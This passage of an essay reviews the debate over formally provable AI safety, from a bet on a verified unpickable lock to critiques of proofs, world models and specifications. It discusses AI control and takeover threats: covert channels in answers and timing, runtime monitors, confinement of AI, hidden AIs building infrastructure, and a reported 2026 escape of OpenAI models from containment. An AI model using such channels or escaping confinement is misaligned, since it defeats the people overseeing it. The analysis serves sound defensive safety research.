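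Expert readers may not catch such an error quickly. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager about a significant result whose proof is flawed, either by a subtle misstatement or by a bug in Lean itself. To count, the proof must pass the automated checks and survive at least 48 hours while at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it. A proof about a lock would probably attract fewer readers, so the builders should publish it early and ask readers to try to find flaws in it.

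### Making the lock and letting experts attack it

A proof covers a design, and a factory then has to produce objects that match that design. Omohundro accepts that nobody can prevent physical failures in general. He wants to bound their probability, limit the damage, and make them harder for an attacker to trigger. For a lock, this would mean measuring the parts and rejecting any outside the range the proof assumed. He also wants trustworthy records of where components came from and how they have been maintained, because a supplier could ship parts that are subtly wrong.

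Expert attacks test the proof's assumptions. New locks often do badly against such attacks. Zetter (2010), in *'Gross insecurity' of high-tech locks exposed*, reported on a three-man team at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, that had defeated an electro-mechanical lock, two deadbolts and an electronic safe. They opened a biometric lock with a paper clip.

If the experts fail to pick the lock, that is weaker evidence than if they succeed. Omohundro notes that testing can't show that a system has no flaws unless it covers every possible input. How much a failed attempt counts depends on who tried, for how long, and what they stood to gain. One commenter suggested an open challenge at DEF CON and thought the organisers might offer a Black Badge, a coveted award there.

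If someone opens the lock using only the permitted abilities, the builders should look for an error in the model, the proof or the manufacturing.

### The terms of the bet

Hatfield-Dodds, who is on the technical staff at Anthropic and comments in a personal capacity, called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach. He predicted that nobody would attempt it, that the design or manufacture would fail, or that someone would pick the lock. Goldhaber bet against him, staking $1,000 to Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, the longest odds on offer.

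For Goldhaber to stay in the bet, three things must exist by the end of 2026:

- a formally verified design for a mechanical lock;
- a proof, as part of that verification, that nobody can pick it mechanically;
- at least three consistent physical copies, not counting prototypes or other designs.

If they do, the bet continues to the end of 2027. Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock by then and failed, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether production happened, the result is neutral and each gives half his stake to a charity they agree on.

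Goldhaber questioned the need for three copies because he thought even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock someone can make only once isn't practically usable, and that a picker might bend a part a few hours into a challenge. He suggested a neutral result if there was only a partial attempt of this kind. Goldhaber then agreed to the three copies, but neither said whether a single finished lock would mean a loss for Goldhaber or a neutral result.

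Hatfield-Dodds added that the design must allow at least a thousand unpickable versions, each with a different key, though nobody has to make them all. Pickers must also have the design in advance, since a secret design might go unpicked only because nobody has found its weaknesses yet. A thousand keys is a low bar, because someone with the adjustable key described above could try them all in an afternoon. A challenge that allowed such a device would need a lock with more possible keys or a limit on attempts.

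The arbiter is Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, who reported being not very informed about the field and expected to defer to the team's majority vote.

### The odds and the current status

Let p be the probability that Goldhaber wins. Ignoring neutral outcomes, his expected gain in dollars is 10,000p − 1,000(1 − p), or 11,000p − 1,000. He breaks even at p = 1/11, about 9%.

Neutral outcomes matter more to Hatfield-Dodds, because one would cost him $5,000, five times what he can win. If he counts the donation as a loss, the bet would be unfavourable to him if the chance of a neutral result were more than 1/6, even if Goldhaber had no chance of winning.

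Goldhaber later put his probability below 10% because no project combining physical and digital security had started by then. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI progress alone might advance the work. A figure just under 10% is close to break-even, so the update doesn't necessarily mean he thought he had made a bad bet.

By July 2026 neither man had posted a settlement in the thread, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere by early December. The first deadline is 31 December 2026. Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win, because although AI might produce a proof in the remaining weeks, someone would also have to design the lock and manufacture three copies.

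### An "unpickable" lock without a proof

In 2026 the engineer behind the video channel Works By Design presented a lock as unpickable and sent a few copies to lock pickers. Vedhathiri (2026) explains in *The Unpickable Lock* that turning the key moves the internal mechanism behind a solid barrier, out of reach of tools. A picker known as Lock Noob opened the lock after more than an hour, according to Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock*.

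Lock Noob opened the lock by impressioning. He gently turned a blank brass key in it, so that the pins left marks wherever there was still too much metal. Then he filed those places down and tried again until the lock turned. The designer had anticipated this attack and added a plastic pin to hinder it, but the pin hardly hindered him, and the teardown showed that part of its top had torn off. A quicker version of the attack, with aluminium foil over a skeleton key, failed because the pins come in from the side.

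The barrier kept tools away from the pins, but the blank key travelled behind it and came back with marks that depended on the correct key. This violates the condition that all failed attempts be alike. Anyone trying to prove that condition would have found the problem before making any parts, if their model allowed for pins marking brass. A model with perfectly rigid parts would not have revealed the attack.

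Separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it may not be enough either. A comment on Hackaday's page describes an earlier lock from another channel, Stuff Made Here, that copied the key's measurements onto intermediate pins and checked those instead. This design is close to Omohundro's idea. But LockPickingLawyer, a lock picker, found several easy ways into the channel's 2020 lock, apparently the same one, without needing impressioning.

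The Works By Design lock came with no formal proof, so it doesn't affect who wins the bet. It does suggest that a small workshop could make several copies of a lock and find experts to attack them, but nobody has supplied the model or the proof.

### What the bet can show

If Hatfield-Dodds wins at the first deadline because no verified lock exists, the result will mostly show that nobody took the project on. It will be better evidence about how much interest the post attracted than about whether anyone can prove a lock unpickable, because his prediction covered both no attempt and a failed one. He had offered to discuss a bet conditional on a registered attempt, which would have distinguished between the two, but the final terms don't include this condition. Omohundro had said only that the projects should happen, not that they would.

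A verified lock that experts had attacked would be much more informative, because people who favour formal methods disagree about this kind of problem. Dougherty (2025), in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, counts mechanical engineering among the fields where a strong optimiser would exploit any specification. He reports that Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the world and the specification than fully embrace layers of imperfect defences. The test would support Omohundro if the lock resisted serious attack, and Dougherty if the lock fell to an effect the model left out.

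A lock is a favourable case for the approach. Hatfield-Dodds, in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, already grants that it suits "well-understood closed domains", and a lock is about as closed as a physical system gets. Success with a lock would therefore be little evidence that the approach could protect a power grid, where attackers have many more ways in and operators can't simply leave everything locked.

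The project will still be open after the deadline. Anyone who takes it up in 2027 could reuse the bet's conditions as a test, preferably with more keys and an adversary class published before the first attempt.

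## Can formal guarantees bind advanced AI?

The case for provable safety has to hold for systems much messier than a lock and against much cleverer attackers. Critics doubt that it can. The three main texts make different claims, so how much an objection matters depends on which text it addresses.

The boldest claims date from 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that anyone who wants to be sure their AGI never lies or escapes must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues accepted bounds on the probability of harm, but still offered their approach as a way to solve the AI safety problem in general. Goldhaber and Omohundro's post is mainly about infrastructure. They expected a larger "formally safe zone" to make an AI takeover more difficult, which could be true even if nobody proves anything about the AI itself. More ambitiously, they also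 hoped to provably prevent runaway self-improvement.

### Large networks are too big to verify

Hatfield-Dodds is not opposed to formal tools. He maintains Hypothesis, a library that about a million developers use to search at random for inputs that make a program behave incorrectly. But in his talk, he called the weights of AI models "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those parameters as exact real numbers doesn't help, because computers round them, and a proof that ignores the rounding describes a different network from the one that runs.

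Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, came to a similar view after seeing the results of one attempt. In 2024 Gross and colleagues produced proofs about toy transformers (small versions of the networks behind language models) doing a toy task. The computation required for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At that rate, a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much computation. Dougherty considers this approximately a negative result, and thinks it was the last chance to verify networks directly in the time available.

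Advocates mostly accept the point about weights. Ammann (2025) largely does so in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but answers that the guarantees were never meant to be about large models. They concern what a model's outputs would do, according to a world model that contains small networks at most. Omohundro had already conceded much the same about large networks, which is why he relies on a gatekeeper. Goldhaber and Omohundro's tenth project likewise applies proofs to an AI's plans and actions.

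Tegmark and Omohundro already had this plan in 2023. They expected that the powerful programs people deploy would generally not be neural networks. A network would learn a task, and then an AI would write the method as ordinary code or extract it from the trained weights. They argued that networks are powerful because of how well they learn, and that after training, ordinary code could run the same method just as efficiently.

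Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe this, because he expects machine learning to keep beating explicit software at the things it does best. Some risky uses would then need another kind of safety. Demanding proofs for those too would be uncompetitive, as a commenter warned in the dispute over project 3. A commenter replying to Ammann asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover, but nobody in that discussion gave an estimate. The AI-written proofs of 2026 cover mathematics and code that people already knew how to specify, so they are little evidence that anyone can turn a network's skill at conversation or driving into a program.

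A hostile AI could also hide a message or a weakness inside a solution that meets the specification. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give the right answer or decline to answer, so each use would convey at most one bit of information. If 1,023 different solutions were acceptable, the AI's choice among them, or its refusal, could convey ten bits. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits.

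A commenter pointed out that the AI might convey more information by varying how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. The uniqueness rule would also make the AI less useful. Most programs have many acceptable versions, so the rule would exclude a lot of ordinary work unless the specification were extremely detailed.

### A proof is about a model

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique that Ammann quotes throughout the reply. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology.

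Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

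Omohundro answered that bridge engineers know the limits of their models, and that many of their bridges have stood for hundreds of years. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But a commenter objected that engineering rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every action available to a stated class of attackers.

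Ammann's main reply is sound over-approximation, the method that kept the tank safe despite an imprecise sensor. Ammann describes this as needing accuracy rather than exactness.

The same idea answers Dickson's objection that a proof would need complete data about starting conditions, because a range that includes the true starting state is enough. For systems that include people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. If these sets are too broad, like intervals that grow too wide, the model will always allow for some disaster and the gatekeeper will block everything.

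In case the model is unsound, Ammann adds a runtime monitor that compares sensor readings with what the model allows. If they disagree, a simpler, more cautious controller takes over. In the heated tank example, a monitor would detect the stronger heater by the third consecutive heating step, which is soon enough if the tank starts cold.

A backup controller can also make the proof easier. In the black-box simplex architecture, the proof only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a condition from which the backup can recover. It doesn't have to show that the AI's plan is safe indefinitely. So proofs could still be useful even if they are feasible only over short periods, as Dickson expects.

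Commenting on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous over-approximations (ones narrow enough to be useful) are feasible. He thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if anybody really had a guarantee.

His remark about monitoring isn't quite fair. The proof shows that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong, so someone could have complete confidence in the proof and still want a monitor. He has a point about the word "guaranteed", though, because a monitor helps only if the model's error shows up in the sensor readings before the harm is done, and a clever attacker would try to keep those readings normal.

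There is little empirical evidence on whether useful over-approximations are feasible. Ammann's example of a good model is the simulation in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges, however, that this approximation has no certified error bound, so the example is evidence that models can be useful but not that they can be sound.

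A better example came up in the comments on Dickson's critique: a 2015 formal verification of ACAS X, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Another commenter noted that the researchers had verified only part of the problem, and had assumed that the planes respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. The result is more substantial than Hatfield-Dodds's "risible" would suggest, but falls far short of what verifying a power grid under attack would require.

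Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough models must be possible. An AI that could endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. But this doesn't show that defenders can have the model they need. An attacker's model only has to be good enough for one plan, while defenders need a model that covers every plan, preferably in a form that people can audit.

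Dickson also accused advocates of promising failure rates of zero. That is a reasonable reading of the 2023 paper, which barely mentions probability before its list of research problems, but it is unfair to the 2024 paper, which allows a guarantee such as "the chance of overheating is at most 1%". Dickson replied that such a guarantee isn't very interesting against an adversary. The arithmetic supports him when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A proven limit of 1% might still be well worth having for accidents.

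### Safety is hard to write down

Even with a perfect model, someone has to decide what to prove. Wei Dai, who had experience with security proofs in cryptography, commented on the original post that even after decades of research, cryptographers often proved a scheme secure and later discovered that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of "secure". Wei Dai expected proofs about AI to be more error-prone, and did not expect there to be decades to improve them.

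Computer checking has since dealt with much of the problem of wrong proofs, but not with wrong definitions, as the errors in Cryspen's specification showed.

Wei Dai has more fundamental doubts about Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposal to formalise money, contracts and voting. Suppose you live in an impregnable fortress, and a hostile AI gives you an argument that is wrong but so convincing that you replace your goals with the AI's. Nobody has broken in, but are your property rights still secure? To answer, you would have to define what it means to subvert a person, and Wei Dai didn't see how to do that without referring to the person's goals.

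Omohundro responded with the smaller aim of proving that mechanisms such as prediction markets and voting systems do what their designers intended. Wei Dai found this more feasible, but asked how it could then be an alternative to pausing AI. Omohundro said it was only the initial stage, without which nobody could build the more advanced solutions.

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro imagined a top-level contract that might encode basic human values, but they advised starting with properties that are easy to specify. One of their examples is that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

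A commenter on Dickson's critique, who supports proof-carrying code, described a requirement that is hard to specify even in pure software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that it resists attacks on itself. But suppose the program must also never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Nobody can state this requirement precisely without knowing about the server and its bug. The programmer could forbid the program from affecting anything, but then it would be useless.

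Omohundro's plan avoids this problem by making the server's owner responsible. If the owner has proved that no series of requests can harm the server, it doesn't matter what other people's programs send. This is a good answer for rebuilt systems, but older ones would remain exposed. Omohundro expects the transition to be very challenging, possibly with great hardship and loss of life.

Ammann also prefers limited specifications, which state the conditions a particular system must avoid and leave out most of what people value. This makes them easier to write, but the choice of conditions still matters. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure can track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it.

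The dispute over DNA synthesis machines is largely about what the specification was supposed to be. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that these machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI design tools would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is harmless, which he said would require something like a thousand years of scientific progress. Omohundro replied in his comment to Ammann that they had never proposed this. In their proposal, he said, a safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else.

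Proving that a sequence is harmless requires a model of everything it might do, whereas a machine enforcing a list only has to compare the request with the entries. The proof then has to show that nobody can get around that comparison. The 2023 wording suggests Hatfield-Dodds's interpretation, so his criticism was fair to the paper, but it doesn't apply to the version Omohundro now defends.

In that version, the board has to make the difficult judgements, and no proof will reveal its mistakes. The machine will also refuse harmless requests that the board hasn't considered yet. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the opposite, a machine that provably cannot make certain forbidden things. It would be more convenient but would not stop a danger that nobody had listed. Goldhaber and Omohundro left these machines out of their post, so a reader who starts there can set this dispute aside.

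### An AI can act outside the verified systems

One commenter told Omohundro that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet, without attacking any protected infrastructure, until it had what it needed to take over. Omohundro conceded that hidden AIs are a "potentially huge" issue. His designs for a peaceful future require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the risk is highest before that happens. He hoped that sensor networks with proven limits on what they reveal might make treaties against hidden AIs enforceable, but he added that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

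This concession damages the 2023 paper more than the post. Tegmark and Omohundro relied on global standards that would prevent powerful hardware from running any code without a proof. The chips already in use have no such check, and by early 2025 Omohundro suspected that models small enough for a phone could cause harm. The post's case for hardening infrastructure doesn't need universal coverage, because a well-protected power grid is harder to attack wherever the attacker's AI runs.

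People will also be tempted to do without the gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds argues that an AI built only to answer questions becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it what to do next and sends its answers to a robot. Omohundro sees this as a reason to secure the things an agent could act on.

Ammann claims a narrower scope for the approach than the 2023 and 2024 papers do. Ammann says it suits fields with a solid scientific basis and without too much chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and it is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is also meant only for AI systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly but can't discover and exploit new physics just by computing. The aim is to contain such a system and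 get useful work out of it, without trying to change its goals.

These limits are sensible, but Hatfield-Dodds complained in his comment that advocates apply them selectively. He said they discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that rigorous guarantees are feasible, then claim that current or near-future AI needs such guarantees when arguing that they are important. He admitted that different people often make the two arguments, but his complaint fits the 2024 paper quite well, since Dalrymple and colleagues include household robots and medical diagnosis among their examples.

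Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, starting with software and critical infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but says it isn't really an AI safety agenda. A commenter disagreed, because someone with different intentions could steal a powerful AI that its developer had built carefully. In 2026, OpenAI's models got out of systems the company had built to contain them, which supports the commenter's view.

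### Proof as one layer of defence

Dougherty's October 2025 position gives up on a complete guarantee but keeps much of the practical work. He compares formal verification to a slice of Swiss cheese. Each layer of defence has holes, but several layers together are safer because an attacker has to get through all of them. A proof can make one piece of software solid, but attackers can still exploit the gap between the world and the specification, or use side channels, which are routes the specification ignores, such as the timing of a response.

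Dalrymple and colleagues show how redundancy can reduce risk. If two safeguards each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail together at most once in a million uses. Independence is a strong assumption when an intelligent attacker can look for one weakness that defeats both.

Dougherty wants to use proofs in two main ways. The first is to harden infrastructure well beyond what the threat from human attackers would justify, because this could slow down an AI that had escaped. The second is to confine AI behind an interface that accepts code only with a proof that the code meets the specification. He thinks a superintelligence could probably still get out, but he expects AI to become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, which would leave a period when the confinement is worth having. The mathematical proofs of 2026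 bear out his forecast about AI's skill at writing proofs, but nobody knows how long the useful period will last.

Omohundro wants to close the gap between the world and the specification, but in practice he and Dougherty differ less than this suggests. Omohundro has acknowledged that people will probably have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time. He still sees every unproven part as a potential vulnerability, and hopes eventually to model whole systems and prove them secure. Dougherty doesn't share that hope, so he plans to keep the other layers.

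The disagreement affects which project to choose. Verified software is worth having on either view, but the formal models of physical systems and mechanical engineering (projects 4 and 7) are much more attractive to someone who shares Omohundro's hope that the gap can be closed.
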